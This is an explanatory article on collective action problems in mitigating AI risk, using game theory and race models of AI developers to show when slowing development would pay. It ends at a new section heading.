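# Collective action problems in mitigating AI risk

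## What a collective action problem is

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (the firms that build the most capable AI systems) signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. They said that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone.

A collective action problem is a situation in which each party, by doing what is best for itself, helps bring about a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. In overfishing, for example, each boat gains by catching more fish, but if every boat does so, the stock collapses and all of them lose their living. Cullity (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, separates such cases from coordination problems, where people want the same outcome but miss it for lack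 of information. Two friends who agree to meet "at the cathedral" in a city with two cathedrals can solve their problem with a phone call. Sharing information helps the fishermen much less, since they may already know that they are catching too much. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, find both kinds of problem in AI. Settling on a common technical platform is mostly a coordination problem, while competition between developers can set each one's interest against the interest of all.

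### Public goods, externalities and free riding

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for everyone else, and that nobody can keep others from using. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light, and her use of it leaves him with no less light. In AI, the closest match is a lower chance of a disaster that would harm everybody. A company that spends money to prevent one also protects its rivals and people who have never used a chatbot, and it cannot charge any of them for that protection. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reported that scientists who met in Venice to discuss AI risks asked the world to recognise AI safety as a global public good for roughly this reason. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*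 (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well the label fits, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

Not everything called safety is a public good. A company that stops its own chatbot from giving customers wrong refunds keeps most of the benefit, so it needs no outside pressure to do it. AI products don't fit the definition very well either. The philosopher Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, called AI itself a public good, but companies sell access to it and can exclude anyone who doesn't pay.

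An externality is an effect on people who had no part in the transaction that caused it. Factory smoke, for example, drifts over people who never bought the factory's products. Externalities can also be welcome, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives an example from AI in which a disaster at one careless frontier company could destroy public trust in all of them, including the careful ones, much as people remember the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a blow to nuclear power in general. The paper concludes that a mandate binding all the companies might raise their profits.

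Free riding means enjoying a good while leaving others to provide it. Juvshik's everyday example is a city subway that every resident wants but would rather not fund. His AI example is a pause in development that some companies observe and others ignore. The companies that ignore it gain an advantage over their rivals and later share in whatever safer technology the pause made possible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the same idea to safety spending. When developers can rely on each other's safety work, they collectively invest less in it than would be good even for them.

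A free rider problem can exist without any free riders. Cullity points out that if nobody contributes, the good is never produced, so there is nothing to free ride on. Some evidence suggests that AI safety is under-supplied in this way. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. We would expect this if safety were a public good, though ordinary carelessness would produce much the same evidence.

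Cullity distinguishes contributing by giving something up for a common effort, such as time or taxes, from contributing by holding back, as a factory does when it limits its pollution. AI safety needs both. Companies can pay for safety research, and they can practise restraint by developing, deploying or using AI more slowly or more safely than they would out of self-interest alone.

### The prisoner's dilemma

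The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game with two players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied the game in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about two prisoners. Kuhn's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) gives a version in which police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept silent than if both confessed.

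The following worked example comes from the encyclopedia's entry on public goods, with two AI developers in place of two townspeople. Suppose a programme of safety work would make a disaster less likely, which is worth 100 to each developer. The programme costs 150 in money and lost time. If both developers show restraint, they split the cost and each gains 100 − 75 = 25. If only one does, it bears the full cost and ends up at 100 − 150 = −50, while the other gains 100 without contributing. If both race, meaning that they develop as fast as possible and accept less safety in exchange, there is no programme and both stay at 0.

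| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | A gets 25, B gets 25 | A gets −50, B gets 100 |
| **A races** | A gets 100, B gets −50 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 25 by doing the same and 100 by racing, so A should race. If B races, A loses 50 by showing restraint and gets 0 by racing, so A should still race. Racing is therefore A's better choice whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 0, although each would have got 25 if both had shown restraint.

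Game theorists would call racing a dominant choice here because it is best for a party whatever the others do. In Kuhn's everyday example, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer Rose's red one, Rose would prefer his blue one, and each must decide separately whether to give their cap away. Whatever the other does, each ends up with more by keeping their own cap, so the swap they both want never happens. An AI company is in the same position if an extra month of testing would hurt it more through lost customers than it would help it through added safety, whether or not its rivals test too.

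The outcome where both race is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing its own choice alone. If only A switches to restraint, its payoff falls from 0 to −50. A concert crowd can get stuck in the same way. Once everyone is standing, anyone who sits down sees only backs, even though they would all see just as well if everyone sat. OpenAI's Charter expresses the fear that AI could end up in such a position, with late-stage development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes that line as a sign that companies see the danger of the race they are in.

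A game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever its payoffs are ordered *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, whatever their exact values. *T* is the temptation to race while the other holds back (100 in the table), *R* is the reward for joint restraint (25), *P* is the penalty when both race (0), and *S* is the sucker's payoff for holding back alone (−50). Other orders give other games, such as the stag hunt, chicken and deadlock, and people disagree about which game AI developers are playing.

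The argument also holds when each player knows only its own payoffs. Neither has to be reckless or wrong about the danger. Two developers who agree completely about the risk will still race if they have these payoffs.

### Larger groups: Olson and Ostrom

The temptation usually grows with the number of players. In one common laboratory game, ten people each receive €10 and decide in secret how much to put into a pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone puts in everything, each goes home with €20. But a euro in the pot returns only 20 cents to the person who put it there, so someone who keeps the whole €10 while the other nine give all of theirs goes home with €28. If all ten reason that way and keep their money, each goes home with only the original €10.

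Olson (1965), an economist, built a general theory on this arithmetic in *The Logic of Collective Action*. He argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act on their common interest, even when they agree unanimously on what would be good for them. Scholars of politics had largely assumed that they would. Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests", and gave three reasons. As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, it becomes less likely that one member or a few would gain enough to justify providing the benefit for everybody, and the group becomes harder to organise.

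Besides size, Olson considered how much individual members gain from the good and whether they notice who contributes. In a privileged group, at least one member gains so much that it would provide the good even if no one else contributed. An intermediate group has no such member but is small enough for people to notice who is shirking, and it may or may not provide the good. In a latent group, nobody notices one person's contribution, and the group gets nothing unless members are individually punished or rewarded. Trade unions use such a reward when they offer their members cheap insurance.

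The few companies at the frontier of AI look most like an intermediate group, so Olson's theory leaves open whether they will manage to act together. Olson also warned that when firms in a market agree to hold back output and raise prices, a single holdout can expand and take the gains for itself, so the agreement often needs every firm to join. A joint slowdown in AI would be only partly similar, because a holdout could take the other companies' customers but could not keep the benefit of a lower risk of disaster for itself.

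Experiments only partly support Olson's predictions. In the pot game and similar games, players typically contribute between 40% and 60% of what would be best for the group, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Contributions fall when the game repeats, though never to zero, and rise when players can talk face to face. Some experiments on group size support Olson, while others found that larger groups can contribute more.

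The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. She studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had an incentive to take too much, and found many that had lasted without either a government or a private owner in charge. In Nepal, where she and her colleagues compiled records on 229 irrigation systems, those run by farmers tended to grow more rice and share water more evenly than those run by the government. The farmers met every year, made their own rules, appointed monitors and punished rule-breakers. Similarly, in her group's experiments, players who could talk and who chose their own system of fines reached about 90% of the best possible result, after subtracting the fines.

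Ostrom did not think that groups always manage this. Cullity lists the six conditions she attached to success:

- members have reliable information about the costs and benefits of what they might do;
- they see the resource as important to their own goals;
- they care about a reputation for keeping their side of a bargain;
- they can communicate;
- they can monitor and punish one another informally, and think it proper to do so;
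- they have leaders, and trust built on earlier successes.

Small, close-knit groups meet these conditions most easily. It helps that frontier AI companies are few and their leaders talk to one another. Monitoring looks harder, because a company trains its models inside its own data centres, whereas a farmer can walk along the canal and see who has opened a gate. Ostrom's cases also concern resources that people use up, such as water and fish. Each user soon feels the damage, but a disaster that has never happened gives no such feedback. She later argued that global cooperation is possible, but likely to work well only if supported by strong national, regional and local efforts.

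### Who faces the problem

Writers on AI describe the problem at four levels. At the individual level, people who work for AI companies, invest in them or buy from them can stop doing so. They can also contribute by moving to safety research or by warning outsiders about what they see at work. But each may suspect that if they withdraw, someone else will take their place.

Companies can delay training or releasing a system, and can share safety research and test results with competitors. States can refuse permits, subsidies or exports of computer chips, and can provide laws, inspectors and treaties. Like companies, states face a collective action problem among themselves. Juvshik notes that if the United States regulated AI research, China and Japan could free ride on its caution. Changes of government make the problem harder, since one government may negotiate safety standards that the next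 one drops, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* observes. The *Singapore Consensus* concludes that coalitions usually handle AI risks better than any single company or country.

The public can withhold votes and acceptance, and can contribute attention and political pressure. Of the four groups, it is the clearest example of a latent group. Olson remarked that people at a large meeting seldom study the issues, because one person's effort will hardly change the decision and everyone lives with the result anyway. Citizens deciding whether to learn about AI policy are in the same position. Someone can take no part in governing AI and still use it every day, so a lack of involvement in one is weak evidence about the other.

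A situation can be a collective action problem for countries without being one for the individuals in them. Cullity points out that nations that last for centuries would all gain from cutting greenhouse gas emissions, but many people who are now old and rich would not, because the damage from climate change will fall mainly on those who live after them. Slowing AI development could similarly benefit a country but harm some of its people, such as a patient waiting for a drug that AI might otherwise discover sooner.

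### What the framing assumes

All of this assumes that unrestrained development carries a serious risk of a disaster that would harm every party, whoever caused it, and that slowing down would reduce that risk.

In the example above, the value of 100 that each developer gets from the safety programme depends on both premises. If the programme were worth only 50 to each, either because the danger is small or because the programme would do little about it, joint restraint would leave each developer at 50 − 75 = −25, while racing would leave each at 0. Both would then prefer that everyone race, and there would be no collective action problem. The problem exists only if the programme is worth more to each developer than 75, their half of the cost.

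People fall below that line for different reasons. Some doubt the danger. De Neufville and Baum themselves stress that AI races are not necessarily dangerous and might bring useful AI sooner; a race becomes a problem when a developer's interest in speed conflicts with the common interest in safety. Others accept the danger but doubt that slowing down would help, perhaps because they think a pause would hand the lead to less careful developers, or that safety researchers need the newest systems to learn anything useful. Someone with that view has no reason to see the failure to slow down as a collective action problem, though they might well see the funding of safety research as one.

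The game also stops being a prisoner's dilemma if the programme is worth more than 150 to each developer. Either developer would then gain by paying for all of it when the other refuses, so racing is no longer the dominant strategy and the game becomes chicken. Two people who both think AI is dangerous can therefore disagree about whether its developers face a prisoner's dilemma if one thinks it is more dangerous than the other does.

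## Which game describes the AI race

The stag hunt, chicken and deadlock differ from the prisoner's dilemma only in how each party ranks the same four outcomes: racing alone (*T*), both holding back (*R*), both racing (*P*) and holding back alone (*S*).

In a stag hunt, the order is *R* > *T* > *P* > *S*. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases a hare gets nothing, so each wants to do whatever the other does. Joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, and both parties prefer joint restraint.

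In chicken, the order is *T* > *R* > *S* > *P*. Two drivers head straight for each other, and whoever swerves loses face. Each hopes to keep going while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst result for both. Each party wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so in equilibrium one races and the other holds back.

In deadlock, the order is *T* > *P* > *R* > *S*. Two shops are in deadlock if each earns more by opening on Sundays whatever the other does, and both earn more when both open than when both stay shut. They have no collective action problem because neither would gain from an agreement to stay shut.

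### A worked example

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both show restraint, they share it. If only one races, it takes the whole prize and leaves the other with 10, perhaps from using the technology later. If both race, each again expects half. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, which destroys the prize and costs each developer 100, whoever caused it. Let *q* be the chance of catastrophe if one developer races and *p* the chance if both do. The payoffs are then:

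- both show restraint: 50 each;
- a lone racer: 100(1 − *q*) − 100*q*;
- a lone restrainer: 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*;
- both race: 50(1 − *p*) − 100*p* each.

Changing only the two probabilities changes the game:

| *q* | *p* | Race alone (*T*) | Both restrain (*R*) | Both race (*P*) | Restrain alone (*S*) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 90 | 50 | 35 | 4.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 40% | 80 | 50 | −10 | −1 | Chicken |
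| 30% | 40% | 40 | 50 | −10 | −23 | Stag hunt |
| 30% | 50% | 40 | 50 | −25 | −23 | Restraint is dominant |

At 5% and 10%, a developer that races gets 90 instead of 50 if its rival is cautious, and 35 instead of 4.5 if its rival also races. Each developer should therefore race whatever the other does, which leaves each with 35 instead of the 50 they would each get if both were cautious.

At 10% and 40%, a developer still gains by racing alone, but joint racing is so dangerous that if its rival is already racing, it does better to stay out and lose 1 than to race and lose 10. At 30% and 40%, even a lone racer does worse than it would by sharing the prize. Each developer would hold back if it expected the other to, but would race if it expected the other to race. At 30% and 50%, each should hold back whatever the other does.

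These results come from two comparisons. Against a cautious rival, racing is better only if *q* is below 25%. Against a rival that is already racing, the developer can ignore the cases in which the rival causes a catastrophe by itself, because the developer's choice makes no difference there. In the remaining cases, joining the race raises the developer's payoff by 40 if all goes well and lowers it by 110 if the developer's own racing causes a catastrophe. Joining is therefore better if the chance of causing one in these cases is below 40/150, or about 27%.

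Deadlock can't arise in this example because speed doesn't make the prize more valuable. Suppose instead that if both race, the technology arrives sooner and is worth 120, or 60 to each. If the developers think the risk is negligible, both now prefer joint racing to joint restraint, and this remains true until *p* reaches about 6%. Someone who thinks the danger is remote and wants new medicines soon probably sees the AI race this way.

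A game can look like deadlock in every round and still be a dilemma overall. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player who develops unsafely against a safe rival earns 2.4 for the round, and the rival earns 0.6. In any single round, both players do better if both are unsafe, earning 2 each, than if both are safe, earning 1 each. But unsafe choices also increase a player's risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Once the risk passes about 13%, both would do better by always being safe, even though unsafe development gives the higher immediate payoff in every round.

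### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

Which game the racers are playing depends on how much risk each one adds, as well as on the total risk. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) examines this for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. In the model, each of two developers can start this process, which brings that developer a benefit of 1 and does expected damage *r* to both. If both start it, the damage doubles. When *r* is 1/4, both prefer to go ahead, and the game is called deadlock. When *r* is 3/4, they face a prisoner's dilemma. When *r* is 3/2, neither should start, whatever the other does.

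Conitzer then assumes that self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does, so that two attempts are no more dangerous than one. With *r* at 3/2, the game becomes a stag hunt. Conitzer compares it to two tenants sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. A tenant living there alone would never light a candle. But if one tenant is already burning candles, the other can't save the house by giving them up, and may as well enjoy them too. Conitzer suspects that the truth lies somewhere between this assumption and the earlier one.

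The same is true in the worked example. If a second racer adds no danger, so that *p* equals *q*, a developer always does better by joining a race. Even if both probabilities were 90%, its expected payoff would be −85 from racing alongside its rival and −89 from holding back.

Chicken needs the opposite assumption, that the second racer is more dangerous than the first was alone. In the worked example, chicken arises only if a lone racer causes a catastrophe less than 25% of the time and a second racer would turn more than 27% of the otherwise safe cases into catastrophes. This could happen if developers cut more corners when a rival is close behind. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) largely rules out chicken by assuming that one country's acceleration is enough to bring the full shared cost. Its model is a prisoner's dilemma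 if the expected gain from a better chance of coming first exceeds that cost, and otherwise a coordination game with the same two equilibria as a stag hunt. The paper acknowledges that the game would change if a second accelerating country made catastrophe more likely.

### The dispute over the label

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. If competitors hold back, a developer that accelerates may capture the whole market, and if they accelerate, a developer that holds back may become obsolete. Yet all developers would be better off if they all held back, because the winner of a hasty race would suffer from an uncontrolled AI along with everyone else. Dasdan calls these arguments plausible but does not claim to have established them. He accepts that if no developer would gain by racing alone, the race is an assurance problem instead.

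*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) gives a reason to expect the dilemma to last. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Overfishing may begin as a prisoner's dilemma, but as the stock shrinks, the damage becomes obvious and cheating yields less, so each fisher may come to prefer joint restraint to overfishing while others hold back. An AI developer's lead doesn't run out as fish do and may even grow, and rivals may get no second round in which to punish the developer that took it. The essay concludes that the game will remain a prisoner's dilemma as long as both sides believe they can race and win. If they came to expect that a racer would lose control of the AI it built, the game would move towards a stag hunt.

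A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that the race is already a stag hunt for anyone who takes the danger seriously. In the post's model, both sides get zero if neither builds superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. A side that builds it alone gains *W*, the value of winning, if it keeps control, and loses *D*, the harm from a catastrophe, if it doesn't. Once the chance of losing control exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), building alone is worse than joint restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

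The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The 25% in the worked example comes from the same formula, since winning alone is worth 50 more than sharing the prize and catastrophe is worth 150 less. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, according to the post. If they also think catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, they are in a stag hunt by their own estimates.

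But they may not think so. One reader replied that winning could be at least as good as a catastrophe would be bad. A company leader might value success very highly for purely personal reasons, hoping that superintelligence would save them from ageing and death. Such a person could put the risk at 30% and still want to build it alone.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma, using the assumptions of people who want the United States to race because they expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. An AI that powerful would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control. Rivals might attack the project before it was finished, and whoever commanded the AI could evade democratic checks at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed, rational states would prefer joint restraint even to racing alone,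 and call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

One of their own examples shows how a state could race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It will then build one, because it fears its rival more than it fears the technology. Calling the race a stag hunt doesn't rule this out, since joint racing is also an equilibrium of a stag hunt.

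Other critics question how much there is to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that the case for racing implies a prisoner's dilemma, but think supporters of racing may overestimate its benefits and overlook that it makes rivals more likely to race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. She wrote in Time in 2023 that the winner of the race might be advanced AI itself.

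*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the winner takes almost everything and a catastrophe would hit everyone, but the size of the risk makes no difference to the decision to race. The paper describes a "suicide region" in which players deploy early even though they expect to lose by doing so, and finds that a higher risk makes this region larger. The flammable house has some of the same logic, because if the rival will race regardless, the danger it creates is there whatever you do. But the tenants have another equilibrium in which neither lights a candle, whereas in the paper's model racing is the only rational strategy.

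Most of this dispute is about the payoffs. Nearly everyone involved would accept that the race is a prisoner's dilemma if developers prefer winning alone to joint restraint, and a stag hunt if they prefer joint restraint but don't want to be the only one holding back. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, uses the prisoner's dilemma for races to build more capable systems, chicken for brinkmanship, and the stag hunt for the adoption of safe practices. The game may therefore vary with the decision, and a company could face all three in the same year.

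### When the parties disagree about the risk

The models above mostly assume that both parties view the danger the same way, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation of their model. In practice, people who have read the same evidence about AI still disagree widely about the risk, so the parties may disagree about which game they are playing.

Suppose developer A believes the 5% and 10% from the top row of the table, while developer B believes the 30% and 40% that make a stag hunt. A will race whatever B does. B would hold back if it expected its rival to do the same, but it knows what A believes and so expects A to race. B then expects −10 from racing and −23 from holding back, so it races too, although only A thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Building trust between them wouldn't help, because B is already right about what A will do.

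If B were even more worried, and believed the 30% and 50% in the bottom row, it would hold back, but A would still race.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe the same difficulty between companies. A less cautious company sees less to lose by exploiting its rivals' restraint. More cautious companies can predict this and expect more harm if that company gets ahead, so they have less reason to hold back. Dasdan makes a related concession that his argument depends on developers including the catastrophic risk in their decisions, and he is less sure of this than he is that the risk is serious.

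Even parties who agree about the danger may have different incentives if one is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states. Under some conditions, the leader prefers to pause because it will probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

### What each label implies for policy

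Askell and colleagues work out what would make a company more willing to cooperate, by which they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety while still competing in other ways. If *x* is the chance that the other company shows restraint, a company should do the same when *xR* + (1 − *x*)*S* is greater than *xT* + (1 − *x*)*P*. They draw five factors from this:

- high trust, which raises *x*;
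- shared upside, a larger gain from joint restraint (*R*);
- low exposure, a smaller loss from holding back alone (a higher *S*);
- low advantage, a smaller gain from racing alone (a lower *T*);
- shared downside, a worse result when both race (a lower *P*).

Ordinary institutions already affect some of these factors. For instance, fines and lawsuits make racing alone less profitable, and customers who pay more for safe products reduce the losses from holding back alone. Which factor matters most depends on the game.

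In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint requires enforcement, because trust alone is not enough. A developer in the top row of the table that was certain its rival would hold back would still race, since it would get 90 instead of 50. A penalty of just over 40 for racing would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did, provided that someone could detect racing and impose the penalty.

In a stag hunt, each developer needs assurance that its rival will hold back. With the payoffs in the table, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 57% likely to do so. Inspections can provide that confidence without changing anyone's payoffs. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections need not be perfect, since neither side wants to cheat on a partner that is keeping its word, and that a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide easily. But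 they warn that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets.

Fear of losing makes each side harder to reassure. If a side that showed restraint alone in the stag hunt lost 50 to its rival instead of gaining 10, the game would still be a stag hunt, but each side would need to be about 85% confident that the other would show restraint too. Weak inspections would be much less likely to provide that confidence.

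Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. A government that doesn't know which game it faces would therefore be safer with penalties than with inspections alone, though rival countries would find penalties harder to agree on.

Trust can backfire in chicken. A developer that becomes surer of its rival's restraint has more reason to race, since it expects a payoff of 80 instead of 50. The outcome depends on credible commitment, meaning a choice that the other side believes you can't take back. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. A developer that has visibly tied itself to racing, for example through data centre contracts it cannot cancel, gives its rival a reason to stay out. But if both developers commit at once, both end up racing, which is the worst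 outcome for each.

A developer's conditional commitment to slow down if its rival does too can lead to joint restraint if it comes with a believable threat to race otherwise. The rival then has to choose between a payoff of 50 for restraint and −10 for racing. But the threat is hard to believe, because once the rival has started racing, the developer would get −10 by racing too and −1 by holding back. To make the threat believable, the developer would have to bind itself in advance.

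In deadlock, the developers have no use for any of these remedies, because both expect a joint slowdown to leave them worse off. Someone who wants them to slow down would first have to change their minds about the risk. But the payoffs in the example cover only the two developers, and a catastrophe would also harm people who had no share in the prize. A government acting for those people could still have good reason to slow the race, though it would be overruling both developers instead of helping them reach a deal they both want.

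## One-shot models of racing and safety

The games above give each developer two choices, racing or restraint. Developers can also choose something in between, such as testing a model for two weeks instead of two months. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model of that choice. The model is one-shot, meaning each team decides once and cannot revise its decision after seeing what the others do.

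Each team has a capability, *c*, and picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

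### How a rival limits the leader's safety

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can win only by going below *s* − 0.2. It would then have a chance of just under *s* − 0.2 of building a safe AI. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by what a safe AI in the leader's hands is worth to the follower. The follower therefore does better by undercutting the leader when

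*s* − 0.2 > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > 0.2/*e*.

To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety level at or below 0.2/*e*. Going lower would only add risk, so it chooses 0.2/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller. For any lead, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.2 | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
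| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the follower would have to cut its safety level below 0.2 to win, which would leave just under a 20% chance that its AI is safe. If it stays behind, there is a 40% chance that the leader's AI is safe, but that outcome is worth half as much to the follower. Both options have an expected value of about 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by cutting safety further.

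Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach this point gradually, each cutting its precautions a little more in response to the other. At full enmity, the leader stops cutting at 0.2 because the follower could then draw level only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. How many precautions the leader takes therefore depends on how far its rival would cut its own, even if the leader would prefer to be more careful.

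Enmity, *e*, is the gap in value between winning and losing, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. The word can mislead, because *e* depends on fear of disaster as well as on feelings towards the rival. A team that values winning at 1, losing at 0 and disaster at −9 has an enmity of 1/10. If its rival assigned the same values, a lead of 0.1 would be enough for complete safety, even if the two disliked each other. Two friendly companies could have a high enmity if both thought disaster was hardly worse than coming second.

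### More teams and more information

The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is small, the teams are nearly equal and the one that skimps most on safety wins, but when *μ* is large, ability matters more and skimping gains little. A larger *μ* lowers the risk in every version of the model, so the paper recommends favouring lines of research where taking risks adds little speed. It also recommends reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

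If every team's capability is public, adding teams always makes the race more dangerous because it tends to shrink the lead. With *μ* at 1, the leader's average margin over the runner-up is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. At full enmity, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. With *μ* at 2 and full enmity, the paper's formulas give these risks:

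| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing about either team's capabilities each expect to win half the time. If one cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 55%, but one in ten of those wins would be a disaster. Its chance of building a safe AI therefore falls from 50% to 49%, so it has no reason to make the cut. Once the teams can see each other's capabilities, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety heavily. A leader far ahead can be completely safe, but the teams were already completely safe when they knew nothing, so these races don't offset the added risk in close ones.

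Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the first column, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Today a company can test a rival's new model the day it comes out, so developers are closer to the last column, at least for released models.

Each finding has an exception. When enmity and *μ* are both low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. When teams know only their own capability, extra competitors can make the race safer. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

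### Why shared ruin may not deter anyone

In most industries, a company can gain by letting a rival go first. If the rival's new drug turns out to be harmful, for example, only the rival pays damages. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that waiting loses this advantage when one developer's failure would ruin everyone, and derives its "suicide region" from this argument.

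In the paper's model, AI costs *I* to deploy. With probability *π* it is safe and worth *V*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each developer loses *D*, regardless of who deployed it. If the winner takes everything, the developer that deploys first expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the other expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. Both expect the same loss from catastrophe, so the advantage of going first is *πV* − *I*.

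Suppose an AI costs 10 to deploy and has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first developer to deploy it gains 60. If it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe in which each developer loses 100. The first to deploy expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, while the other expects −50. Both expect to lose, but the first to deploy does better by 20. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the expected payoffs would be −480 and −500, and going first would still be better by 20.

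With these numbers, the suicide region, where developers deploy at an expected loss, covers any AI worth between 20 and 120. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, the upper limit rises to 1,020.

The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that decides against a first strike keeps the peace, so waiting is worth about 0 to it. The worse a nuclear war would be, the less reason the country has to attack. In the example above, a developer would also wait if waiting were worth 0, since deploying is worth −30.

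If a developer thinks it is more careful than its rival, the severity of a catastrophe matters again, and a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of building a safe AI at 60% and its rival's at 40%, it expects a payoff of −14 from going first and −60 from going second, so its advantage from going first grows from 20 to 46. The paper finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. By the same formula, a developer that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to let the rival go first, and a stronger one the worse a catastrophe would be.

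Two remedies follow from the model. A regulator could make developers deposit money before deployment and keep it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to make developers as cautious as their joint interest requires. According to the paper, nobody could pay that much, but smaller deposits would help. Developers could instead agree to share the prize. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 100, promising the second developer about 45% of the winnings would be enough. Prize-sharing would also lower enmity in the earlier model, since a team would lose less if a rival won.

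### When self-interest favours a pause

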